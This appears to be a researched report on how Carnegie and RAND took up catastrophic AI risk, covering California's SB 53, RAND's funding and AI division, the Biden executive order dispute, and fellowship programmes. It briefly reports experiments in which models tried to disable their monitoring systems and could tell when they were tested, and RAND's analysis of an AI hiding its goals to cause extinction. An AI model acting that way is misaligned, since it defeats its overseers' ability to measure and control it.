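Carnegie's most visible work on AI catastrophe began after Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to build a way to shut down their models and exposed them to new liability for harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom called for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Cuéllar to prepare a report. The California Governor's Office (2025) described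 their task as helping the state to develop "workable guardrails".

The invitation went to Cuéllar by name, and he had sat on the state's highest court and taught at Stanford for years, so it is hard to know how much Carnegie's reputation counted. The report carries a notice that it represents no institution's position, but Carnegie publishes it on its website as its own research. Singer was one of the two lead writers, and Klaus and the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain, who also had a Carnegie affiliation, contributed. Four of the 23 contributors came from Carnegie and 14 from Stanford.

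Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that officials who wait for firm evidence of a danger may act too late, while those who act early may write rules that do nothing. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence. If developers must disclose how they test their models and report what goes wrong, the state will know more when it has to decide on stricter rules.

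The report is cautious about catastrophic risk. It treats fraud, sexual imagery of children, bias and invasion of privacy as established harms of AI, and describes the evidence for AI-assisted hacking, biological attack and loss of control as unclear but growing. It adds that this evidence strengthened between the draft in March 2025 and the final version in June, citing a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists and experiments in which models tried to switch off the systems monitoring them. The report says such behaviour would make it harder to measure what a model can do, because recent models can often tell when someone is testing them, but it does not treat the experiments as a sign of immediate danger.

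Tobacco companies suppressed research into the effects of their products, and oil companies kept their climate findings largely to themselves, so the public learned late. Bommasani and colleagues base much of their argument on this history, though they do not accuse AI companies of the same motives. They conclude that a government should use a company's expertise but have somebody else check its claims, an approach they call "trust but verify". Outside testers are more numerous and varied than any company's staff and do not depend on the company for their pay. But many companies' terms of use allowed them to ban researchers who looked for flaws, so the report favours legal protection for such testing.

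### From the report to SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Most of its duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

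| What the report favoured | What SB 53 contains |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety practices and testing | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model |
| Disclosure of data sources and of how people use models after release | No such duty |
| Independent assessment, with legal protection for outside testers | Large developers must describe their approach to outside assessment, but the law requires no audit |
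| Whistleblower protection that can cover dangers even where no law is broken | Protection for employees who handle critical safety risks and have reasonable cause to believe there is a substantial danger |
| A system for reporting harm | Developers must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or notify an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Thresholds that officials can revise | The state's technology department must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027 |

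The law drew on the working group's report. Its opening findings name the group and repeat several of its principles almost word for word (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The report listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as key instruments for transparency, and the legislature kept that sentence but removed third-party evaluations.

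Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) note in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that an earlier version of the bill would have required third-party audits for some systems, and that earlier drafts set a lower bar for reporting incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California must now rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to find out whether companies keep their promises. The criticism is fair, because the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation only if someone notices it. California enacted most of the "trust" in "trust but verify" but only part of the "verify", which may be why Carnegie's later report on implementing the law took the whole phrase as its title.

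How much credit the working group deserves for the law is unclear. Shared wording proves that the drafters read the report, but SB 53 was introduced in January 2025, two months before the draft report appeared. The vetoed SB 1047 would already have required developers to disclose safety practices, and the leading developers had voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks. The report probably mattered more in settling which parts of SB 1047 could survive, and it gave the governor a respectable reason to sign an AI bill after vetoing the earlier one. Singer, who discloses his part in the report, claims only that the law draws on its principles.

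### What Cuéllar said he feared

Cuéllar's own remarks give little sign that he came to Carnegie to make catastrophic risk its cause. In a talk at George Washington University, apparently in 2024, he named job losses from automation as the most significant potential threat of AI to humans, according to The GW Hatchet, the university's student newspaper. He also raised the danger that AI might help people develop biological weapons, but he worried that claims about misuse would lead to rules strict enough to hold back useful AI. He warned Congress against federal regulation that might hurt American start-ups, saying, "You can't be on the cutting edge and also constrain it."

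The remark about jobs is a reporter's paraphrase, so it may not preserve what Cuéllar meant by "most significant". A person can think that unemployment is the most likely serious harm from AI and that a pandemic would be the worst. Even so, the remark fits poorly with Karnofsky's portrait from the same period. The California report does not resolve the conflict. It omits AI's effects on work because the working group understood the governor's request to be mainly about frontier models. Its emphasis therefore reflects what Newsom wanted to know more than how Cuéllar ranked the dangers.

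On 21 January 2026, six days after Carnegie announced that Cuéllar would step down in July, Anthropic (2026) announced that he had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust selects members of the company's board and advises it on the benefits and risks of advanced AI, and its trustees hold no financial stake. Cuéllar spoke then of "global security, democratic institutions, and human welfare", concerns broader than catastrophic risk. For about six months he led an institute whose scholars wrote about the regulation of frontier AI while he helped to choose the directors of a company subject to that regulation. The appointment came too late to explain what Carnegie did between 2022 and 2025.

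### An institutional priority, or one group's?

Carnegie made AI a priority and said so in its 2024 annual report, in a passage about "inclusive, innovative, and safe progress" that covers open models, African governance and European regulation as well as safety. AI is much less prominent in the rest of the report. In his opening letter, Cuéllar mentions it once, as the subject of talks with Chinese experts, and writes considerably more about nuclear risk. None of the twelve publications featured in the report is mainly about AI.

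Carnegie Endowment (2026) began its summary of his presidency with a task force on nuclear proliferation, then credited him with new programmes on climate and global order, with having "built expertise on artificial intelligence", and with stronger work on democracy and India. Climate got its own programme, while AI stayed inside an existing technology programme.

Carnegie did not visibly cut back other subjects to make room for AI either. The largest new gifts in the 2024 report were $10 million from the chair of the board for the endowment and for work on Russia and the Middle East, $7 million from the Japanese government for a chair in nuclear disarmament, and $5 million from a new trustee. Carnegie's net assets grew by $47 million that year. Because the budget was growing, Cuéllar could add AI specialists without taking posts from the work on Ukraine or nuclear weapons.

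The accounts end before the California report and the 2025 grant. AI work has probably taken a larger share since, but it would have to grow a great deal to become a priority across the institution. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on policy, and catastrophic risk from AI became a priority for only a handful of its more than 170 experts, mainly in the technology programme and for a time in Palo Alto. Carnegie's president created opportunities for the work and put his name to its best-known result.

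## How did RAND come to build a division around AI and global risks?

RAND studied the possible destruction of civilisation long before it studied AI catastrophe. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the RAND strategist Herman Kahn argued that a country could fight and win a nuclear war, and he asked in one chapter whether the survivors would envy the dead. According to InfluenceWatch, other RAND researchers helped Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, develop the doctrine of mutually assured destruction, and Stanley Kubrick mocked RAND as the "Bland Corporation" in *Dr. Strangelove*. In *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told Schneider that some RAND staff of that period had turned down a pension because they expected to die in a nuclear blast before they could draw it.

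RAND was also involved in early AI research. Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw worked there in the mid-1950s when they and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved mathematical theorems and is often called the first AI program. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 RAND paper by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, argued that the field had mistaken a few early successes for progress towards human intelligence.

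Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn held workshops with specialists in AI and nuclear security for *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). They concluded that AI could upset nuclear deterrence by 2040 even if no one let a machine launch a missile. Better sensors and data analysis might allow one state to track another's submarines and mobile launchers. The second state might then fear losing its weapons and fire them first. RAND had therefore published work on how AI could contribute to a catastrophe four years before Matheny arrived.

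### The trustees' choice in 2022

Matheny succeeded Michael Rich as president in July 2022. The trustees selected him from more than 200 candidates, according to RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022). By 2023 the board included Richard Danzig, who wrote *Technology Roulette*. Danzig may have favoured a candidate who shared his worry about losing control of military technology, but there is no public evidence of how he or any other trustee argued. Matheny's years in intelligence and the White House would also have recommended him to any institute that depends on federal contracts.

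When he started, he announced three priorities: making democracies more competitive, preventing technological disaster, and countering what RAND calls "Truth Decay", the shrinking role of facts in public life. He said he hoped future historians would remember him for "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater". A reduction of one in ten billion would save, on average, less than one of the eight billion people now alive, so he was probably both joking and counting the generations that extinction would prevent.

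Matheny's main example of technological danger was viruses, not AI. He said that someone could synthesise a new virus for $100,000, while a vaccine would cost more than $1 billion to develop. He had been concerned about this for about twenty years. He was working on HIV prevention in India when scientists announced that they had made poliovirus in a test tube, and he began reading everything he could find on biotechnology and risk. He wrote to Andrew Marshall, a former RAND researcher who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, and Marshall introduced him to the national security world.

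He also planned for RAND to study China as deeply as it had once studied the Soviet Union, and to work on ageing, chronic illness and climate change. An outsider reading the announcement in 2022 could have predicted more research on catastrophic risk, but not that so much of it would be about AI.

### Money the president could direct

RAND's president has limited control over most of its budget. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements* show that federal agencies supplied 92% of its revenue from American contracts and grants in the year to September 2025, and 89% the year before. Federal sponsors bring RAND the questions they want studied. Matheny told Schneider that RAND persuades the sponsor to reframe the question perhaps a third of the time, but that the sponsor "owns" the question and RAND owns the results. Within those limits, researchers mostly choose which projects to join, with little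 direction from management.

A discretionary gift is not tied to a research question set by the sponsor. Matheny could give the money to a programme or centre, whose director then chose the studies without waiting for an agency to request them.

Open Philanthropy began funding RAND on these terms nine months after Matheny took over. It said it made the first gift because it admired his work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House, and believed RAND could use the money well.

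| Award | Amount | Use that Matheny chose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5m | A technology policy training programme and a research fund on emerging technology and security |
| October 2023 | $10.5m | The same two, plus RAND's graduate school and a new China research centre |
| April 2024 | $2.5m | The training programme and the research fund |
| July 2024 | $5m | Emerging technology initiatives |
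| August 2024 | $6m | The Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5m | The same four uses as in October 2023 |
| Undated | $14m | Research on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and training for people entering the field |

The first six gifts total $32 million. Open Philanthropy made the seventh through its biosecurity programme, which brings the sum to $46 million.

Matheny seems to have had real freedom in spending this money. Open Philanthropy classed the first six gifts under potential risks from advanced AI, but recorded that some of the October 2023 gift went to the China centre. RAND's *International Chairs* lists China's internal politics, demographic problems and environment among the centre's subjects. These have little to do with AI, but they match the needs Matheny described for RAND in 2022. Good Ventures lists the China centre and the graduate school again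 among the uses of the May 2025 gift.

This freedom had limits. Open Philanthropy spread its funding for RAND over six grants in just over two years, so it could have stopped whenever it disliked the results. It had also funded the centre Matheny ran before and knew how he thought. It therefore had little need to attach conditions to its grants.

The gifts were small compared with RAND's revenue. Four of the six gifts for AI, worth $24 million, fell in RAND's accounting year ending September 2024.

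| Year to September | Discretionary gifts for AI | RAND's revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $5.5m | $467.2m | 1.2% |
| 2024 | $24.0m | $510.7m | 4.7% |
| 2025 | $2.5m | $555.7m | 0.4% |
| All three | $32.0m | $1,533.6m | 2.1% |

Adding the undated biosecurity gift would raise the three-year share to 3%, if it fell in that period.

Most of RAND's revenue is tied to contracts, so donations are a more useful comparison than total revenue. RAND recorded $32.7 million in contributions in the year to September 2024. One funder made four gifts that year, and if RAND counted them all as contributions, they made up nearly three-quarters of the total. Matheny said in 2023 that RAND had at least as much unconstrained money, in absolute terms, as CSET or RAND itself in its early years. He credited foundations and some unusually ambitious projects for the Office of Net Assessment.

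The accounts also suggest that the "discretionary" money may have come with restrictions. Only $3.8 million of the contributions RAND received in the year to September 2024 came without donor restrictions. RAND's accountants must therefore have treated most of Open Philanthropy's money that year as restricted by time or purpose, unless they recorded it under grants or in another year. Matheny could choose how to spend the money, but perhaps only within a field that Open Philanthropy had named.

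Open Philanthropy's next gift was for a specific project, Canary, which aims to develop better tests for dangerous capabilities in AI systems and share the findings with policymakers. Longterm Wiki's *RAND* lists the gift as $10 million over three years, awarded in September 2025. By then RAND had AI specialists who could propose a project of that size, and its contributions from all donors had nearly tripled in a year, to $96.7 million.

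The rest of RAND was under strain. RAND's expenses rose by $80 million in the year to September 2025, and in October it announced 192 layoffs across its offices, saying that it was returning to the staffing levels of a few years earlier. InfluenceWatch breaks the layoffs down by location, not by field, so its figures don't show whether AI displaced other subjects. In any case, money for Canary could not have paid for a post in education research.

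### The Global and Emerging Risks division

RAND gathered much of the new work in a division called Global and Emerging Risks. The division existed by March 2025, when Matan Chorev, a former State Department official, joined RAND as the division's deputy director. RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) lists the division's subjects as AI, biotechnology, climate change and competition between states. RAND lists the division's leaders, centres and donors, but not its founding date, budget or number of staff.

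Its main units are:

- the Center on AI, Security, and Technology, under Sella Nevo
- the Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work), under Joel Predd
- the China Research Center, under Jude Blanchette
- the Forecasting Initiative, under Marie Jones and Anthony Vassalo

The division also houses a centre on American grand strategy and the Pardee Center, which studies policy over very long periods. RAND opened the Pardee Center in 2001, so the division grew partly by moving existing teams under a new name. The AI centre may have a similar history. Open Philanthropy recorded the August 2024 gift as going to a Technology and Security Policy Center, which RAND no longer lists. RAND also no longer lists the Meselson Center for biological and technological risks, which Nevo used to run. In December 2023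 he told VentureBeat that the Meselson Center was RAND's youngest centre and one of its smallest, with a handful of researchers and enough money to hire more.

Many of the division's donors come from the network that first promoted concern about AI catastrophe, including Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Cambridge centre on existential risk. Others, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, have no such background. Michael Tang, whose surname is on two RAND chairs in Chinese studies, is another donor.

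Matheny's approach to hiring also had something in common with that network. He told Schneider that interviewers for some posts on long-term issues ask candidates how they think about compassion towards future generations. The training programme may have widened the pool of recruits. Open Philanthropy's gifts probably paid for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Fellowship, which let fellows choose how to spend about 80% of their time and reserved the rest for policy analysis.

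Jim Mitre, the division's first known head, had spent more than a decade in the Defense Department, where he directed work on the 2018 National Defense Strategy and advised the deputy secretary on data and AI. In January 2026 RAND made him chief research officer, in charge of its American research and of setting research priorities (RAND, 2026). Chorev took over the division two months later.

Mitre's promotion is a better sign of AI's standing at RAND than the division's name, because he now also has a say over research on health and education. The promotion need not mean that AI will crowd out that research. Mitre had earlier run a conventional defence programme at RAND, which could have qualified him for the post without any work on AI. Federal sponsors will also still pay for most of the research, whatever priorities he sets.

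### What the researchers found

RAND's best-known experiment on AI tested whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest reported the results in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). They recruited small teams to play attackers in invented scenarios and gave them seven weeks, with up to 80 hours' work per person. Some teams could use only the internet, while others could also use one of two large language models. Experts then judged whether each plan would work, biologically and in practice.

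The teams with a language model did not do statistically significantly better than the teams without one. The result was notably unalarming for an institute with funders who worried about this danger. But the researchers compared only about a dozen teams, so they could have missed anything short of a large effect. They also tested only written plans. A team with a good plan might still fail in the laboratory, and a model might help more there than with planning.

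The result is out of date as a guide to what AI can do, because the models dated from 2023. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, also at RAND, reached a much more worrying conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They questioned three models released in 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged that the answers could guide someone through the work. They did not compare people with and without AI, so they did not measure how much the models help. Even so, their paper and the test in which OpenAI's o3 outscored most expert virologists together make the earlier finding a poor basis for reassurance.

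In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), an analytical paper on the race to build AGI, Mitre and Predd asked what governments should prepare for if AGI is possible but nobody knows when it will arrive or what form it will take. The five problems are a sudden decisive weapon, a broader shift in the balance of power, non-experts gaining the ability to build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability.

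On the last problem, the race for AGI, Mitre and Predd argued that states might stumble into a war even if nobody ever builds it, because leaders would act on what they feared a rival was about to achieve. Trying to solve one problem can therefore worsen another, since a government that rushes to get the decisive weapon first gives its rivals more reason to strike early. The argument is close to what Geist and Lohn had said about submarines and missile launchers, and to RAND's Cold War studies before that. The paper does not estimate how likely any of the five problems is, so later advances in AI have not refuted it, but it also gives officials little help in deciding which to tackle first.

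RAND's researchers have not settled on a common view of the risk of extinction from AI. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon began *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as sceptics. One of the team wrote in Scientific American that they had doubted whether forecasts of the probability of extinction were useful to policymakers. They instead examined how an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate warming of the atmosphere. They found each extremely hard to carry out but could not rule out the last two. An AI would have to have extinction as its goal, control physical systems, keep running without human maintenance, and hide its purpose for long enough to succeed.

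The study drew criticism from people who think the danger is greater. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected to how the researchers dismissed particular methods of killing. A reader replied that critics should then describe a method that would work, and that losing control of an AI would not make nuclear weapons any deadlier. The reply is reasonable, but a list of known methods cannot include those that only a more capable mind would think of, which are the ones that most worry people who fear superintelligence.

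Five RAND experts had already debated the subject in public and disagreed over whether AI threatened human existence at all, as RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024) describes. Open Philanthropy's money had not produced a shared opinion among them.

Not all of RAND's work on catastrophe depended on philanthropy. In December 2022 Congress passed a law requiring the Department of Homeland Security to assess threats that could set back or end human civilisation, and the department used RAND researchers to do it. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced their report, which covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes.

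### The dispute over Biden's executive order

RAND's work on AI became a political issue because of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The dispute centred on section 4, especially a reporting rule in section 4.2. The order required the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to obtain information from companies developing the most powerful models (Federal Register, 2023).

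The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), how the weights were protected, and the results of tests in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, these results had to include any tests the companies had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and models that could copy themselves. The rule applied at first to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters.

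*Politico* reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped to write the order. Senator Ted Cruz summarised the article in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order, and a RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions. *Politico* reported that RAND's senior information scientist and others had done more, supplying "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. VentureBeat identified the scientist as Jeff Alstott, who had worked with Matheny in the White House and moved to RAND in 2022.

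The two descriptions are compatible, since a recommendation can be a long draft that officials then rewrite. Cruz added that the order contained all six proposals Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee. But Alstott testified less than six weeks before Biden signed, when much of the drafting was probably complete, so he may have been describing ideas the White House already had.

*Politico* also connected the order to RAND's funding. VentureBeat repeated *Politico*'s findings that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and that Matheny and Alstott were "well-known effective altruists". Matheny was also a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Carnegie's president later joined. He therefore helped oversee a company that the reporting rule was likely to cover while RAND was advising on the rule. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic,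 which weakens the objection to his dual role but does not remove it.

Nevo told VentureBeat that the article had a "conspiratorial tone" and that RAND had advised policymakers for decades. He said that he and his Meselson Center had not been directly involved in the order or known about it, though their work might have influenced parts of it indirectly. He also pointed out that AI companies had promised the White House to protect their model weights months before RAND published *Securing Artificial Intelligence Model Weights*, which he had written with Alstott, Matheny and two others.

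Nevo's point about the earlier promises is strong because it shows that this part of the order had another source. His denial covers much less than it might seem to, since *Politico* had placed his co-author Alstott at the centre of the drafting. Nevo also said that effective altruists had until recently been among the few people working on AI security, so anyone with long experience of the subject had probably met them. This explains the connections but doesn't show what effect they had.

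In September 2024, Cruz, then the senior Republican on a committee that Democrats controlled, wrote to Matheny and gave RAND two weeks to respond. He asked for a detailed account of RAND's part in the order and the names of everyone there who had worked on it. He also asked whom RAND had hired from the federal government since the order, which staff other organisations had paid, and which federal grants and contracts concerned AI or misinformation. Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) notes that he also requested a list of meetings.

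Parts of the letter were wrong or overstated. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, but it is a separate grantmaker whose main backer had invested in one of them. He wrote that Matheny sat on Anthropic's trust, but VentureBeat had reported that Matheny's term would end in December 2023. Cruz mainly argued that the order would let the government control speech. The reporting rule required companies to disclose tests and security measures, but it did not regulate what their models could generate. Its closest connection to speech was a requirement to report tests on using AI to influence events.

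Cruz's complaint that the order would protect established AI companies deserves more attention, since large firms can usually bear compliance costs more easily. But no model known to the public in October 2023 had reached the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the rule would affect the richest developers first and leave small ones alone. Cruz had a stronger point when he asked who had drafted which parts of the order. A president can take advice from anyone, but the public learned of RAND's role in a major order from a newspaper, not from the White House.

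President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and AGORA now lists it as defunct. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule four months earlier but had not adopted it. California's SB 53, a state law, uses the same threshold as the order.

The quarrel did RAND no visible financial harm. Its income from contracts and grants was $426 million in the year to September 2025, almost exactly the same as the year before, even though Trump was president for more than eight months of that year. Many of those contracts, however, will have begun before he took office. The scrutiny has also continued, and in April 2026 the Washington Examiner asked RAND for Matheny's comments on the people he had hired at the White House.

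## Does funding decide what gets studied?

In October 2023 *Politico* published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy's influence on AI policy. Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesman, told *Politico* that RAND's "strict guidelines" stop any funder from influencing its analysis. Such guidelines deal mainly with the risk that money changes what scholars conclude. Even if they work, the money could still have mattered a great deal, because a funder can back people who already share its view, pay for posts that an institute could not otherwise afford, or draw scholars to a subject they would have left alone.

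### Four things a grant can do

| Possible effect of the money | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The funder selects people who already hold a view | The scholar took the same position in print before the grant | The scholar had no position, or a different one, before the grant |
| The institute can hire | Posts begin with the grant and end with it, after earlier attempts to pay for them failed | The institute fills the same posts from its own money |
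| Scholars change subject | Existing staff turn to the funder's subject while similar scholars elsewhere do not | Scholars without such a grant turn to it at the same time |
| Scholars change their conclusions | Drafts change after the funder reads them, or researchers with different funders answer the same question differently | The institute publishes results that the funder would not welcome |

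A list of grants shows the donor, date and sum, but not how the money affected what an institute published. Suppose a foundation gives an institute $300,000, and a year later the institute publishes a paper arguing that AI developers should need a government licence. The author may have favoured licences for years. The institute may have used the grant to hire the author, or moved someone over from work on cybersecurity. Or the author may have doubted the idea until the foundation's staff made their preference clear.

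To tell whether funding decided what an author studied, a researcher would need to know what the author would have written without the money. The best comparison would be between scholars who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one, but foundations rarely publish rejected applications.

Paul Scharre of CNAS had published a book on autonomous weapons two years before Open Philanthropy made a grant specifically for his work in 2020, so he was already worried about machines that people cannot control. After the grant, he called for licences for advanced AI. The grant may have changed his mind, but by 2023 licensing also had supporters as different as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley.

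The timing is clearer for Jeff Alstott, the RAND scientist who later helped with Biden's executive order. On 19 April 2023, in the same month as Open Philanthropy's first discretionary gift to RAND, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people at the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet, and RAND later said this was because the proposal was not final. Since the proposal had already been shared so widely, it probably owed little to a gift made that month. Open Philanthropy had more likely found an institute where some people already agreed with it.

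A funder that selects people who already hold certain opinions still affects policy, because its money lets them publish more, travel more and hire assistants. Readers should then check whether researchers with opposing views also have funding. But if the funder changes the conclusions, readers should not rely on the papers at all. RAND's finding in 2024 that chatbots gave no significant help in planning a biological attack counts against the idea that Open Philanthropy was buying conclusions at RAND, at least in any crude way.

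### Paying for people

Open Philanthropy generally chooses causes by asking how much is at stake, how little others are spending and how much good more money could do. AI catastrophe did well on the second criterion because few foundations were funding work on it in the 2010s. It was much less clear what to ask governments to do, as Open Philanthropy had admitted when it launched CSET. A funder with that doubt has good reason to fund experts instead of a campaign for a particular bill, because experts can respond to events that nobody foresaw when the grant was made.

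CSET was the largest investment of this kind, but Open Philanthropy has also supported individual scholars, given institute heads money to allocate, and funded advocacy. In late 2022 it gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, told *Politico* that the organisation also funded many people in AI policy who did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe.

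The most disputed method of funding is the fellowship. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, recruits people with technical knowledge and pays them to work in government offices and policy institutes. Its founders started the programme while working as consultants to Open Philanthropy, which set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) reports a further $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, and millions more through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from wealthy individuals. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, and Jason Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

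Horizon can pay fellows in government under the law that Matheny used to bring Ben Buchanan into the White House, so the host office gets a specialist without paying the salary. By October 2023 Horizon fellows were working for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators leading on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, though Young's fellow dealt mainly with biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing regime with Hawley, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Others worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.

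The Washington Examiner later counted nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. RAND, CSET and the conservative Heritage Foundation have also hosted fellows. For an institute, a fellowship works much like a small grant to hire someone, and it lets the institute judge the person before offering a permanent job. Heritage's participation suggests that demand for technical staff extends well beyond institutes that fear an AI catastrophe.

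### The case against the fellowships

Some of Horizon's critics object mainly to its focus on existential danger. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told *Politico* that this focus would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who helped write the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might pay attention to AI only once. Hiday replied that analysts could study catastrophe and other harms at the same time. That is true, but it doesn't address Venkatasubramanian's concern about legislators' attention.

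California's SB 53 gives the critics some support. It deals only with catastrophic risk, although the report that informed it treated fraud and bias as better-established harms. However, California covers some of the other harms in separate laws, so a bill on catastrophic risk need not have displaced attention to them.

Another objection concerns loyalty. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows in Congress should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Senator Ted Cruz made a similar complaint in 2024 about outside-funded appointees in the Biden administration. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about secrecy. He compared Horizon to a hypothetical foundation linked to the pro-Israel lobby that supplied Congress with foreign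 policy experts. He called for full disclosure of where fellows come from.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, answered that the programme does not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk, or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Spokespeople for Blumenthal and Heinrich said that the senators made their own policy decisions. Zwetsloot did not answer when *Politico* asked how much of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

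A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 complicates the denials. It said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts", but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. This would have encouraged some people to apply and put others off, so it could have shaped the group of fellows before anyone read an application, even though it fell short of a test of belief. The wording later disappeared from Horizon's page about the fellowship.

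Stretton's rule would be hard to apply fairly, because most foundations pay for expertise in subjects they care about. The American Association for the Advancement of Science and TechCongress also fund technology fellows in Congress. Zwetsloot said he would prefer government offices to have their own permanent experts, partly so that company lobbyists could not overpower them. Skaggs's demand for disclosure is easier to meet. Horizon already names fellows and their hosts on its website, but readers of the site may not learn who ultimately pays.

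There is little evidence of what Horizon's fellows have changed. Its own profiles describe one who supported export controls while at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow, and in August 2025 he introduced a bill to put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of foreign ones. His office did not tell the Washington Examiner whether the fellow had worked on it. Even if the fellow wrote the bill, Banks may have wanted one like it anyway, since a senator worried about China is more likely to ask for an expert on chips.

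Technical staff may also make an office more cautious. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a former congressional staffer who says that technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. Comparing bills from offices with fellows to bills from similar offices without them would be more informative than the fellows' biographies.

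### The Anthropic connection

People who suspect that concern about catastrophe serves somebody's investments point mostly to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz invested in the company's $124 million funding round in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board in 2023. Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy also had ties to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017, a year after Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana.

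Three heads of policy institutes have served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: Matheny of RAND, Cuéllar of Carnegie, and Richard Fontaine of CNAS, who joined in June 2025. RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's role for conflicts of interest and called him "financially disinterested". But a person who helps govern a company may come to trust it for reasons unrelated to money, which a review of financial interests would not detect.

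Raji argued that licences would entrench the leading developers, because few other companies could meet the requirements. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden only the companies with the most money, and so help smaller ones. They are describing different kinds of rule. As Levine said, a rule that applies only above a high threshold of computing power does not affect most start-ups. But a start-up that wants to compete at the frontier must eventually cross that threshold, and a licence that Anthropic already holds could then be an obstacle.

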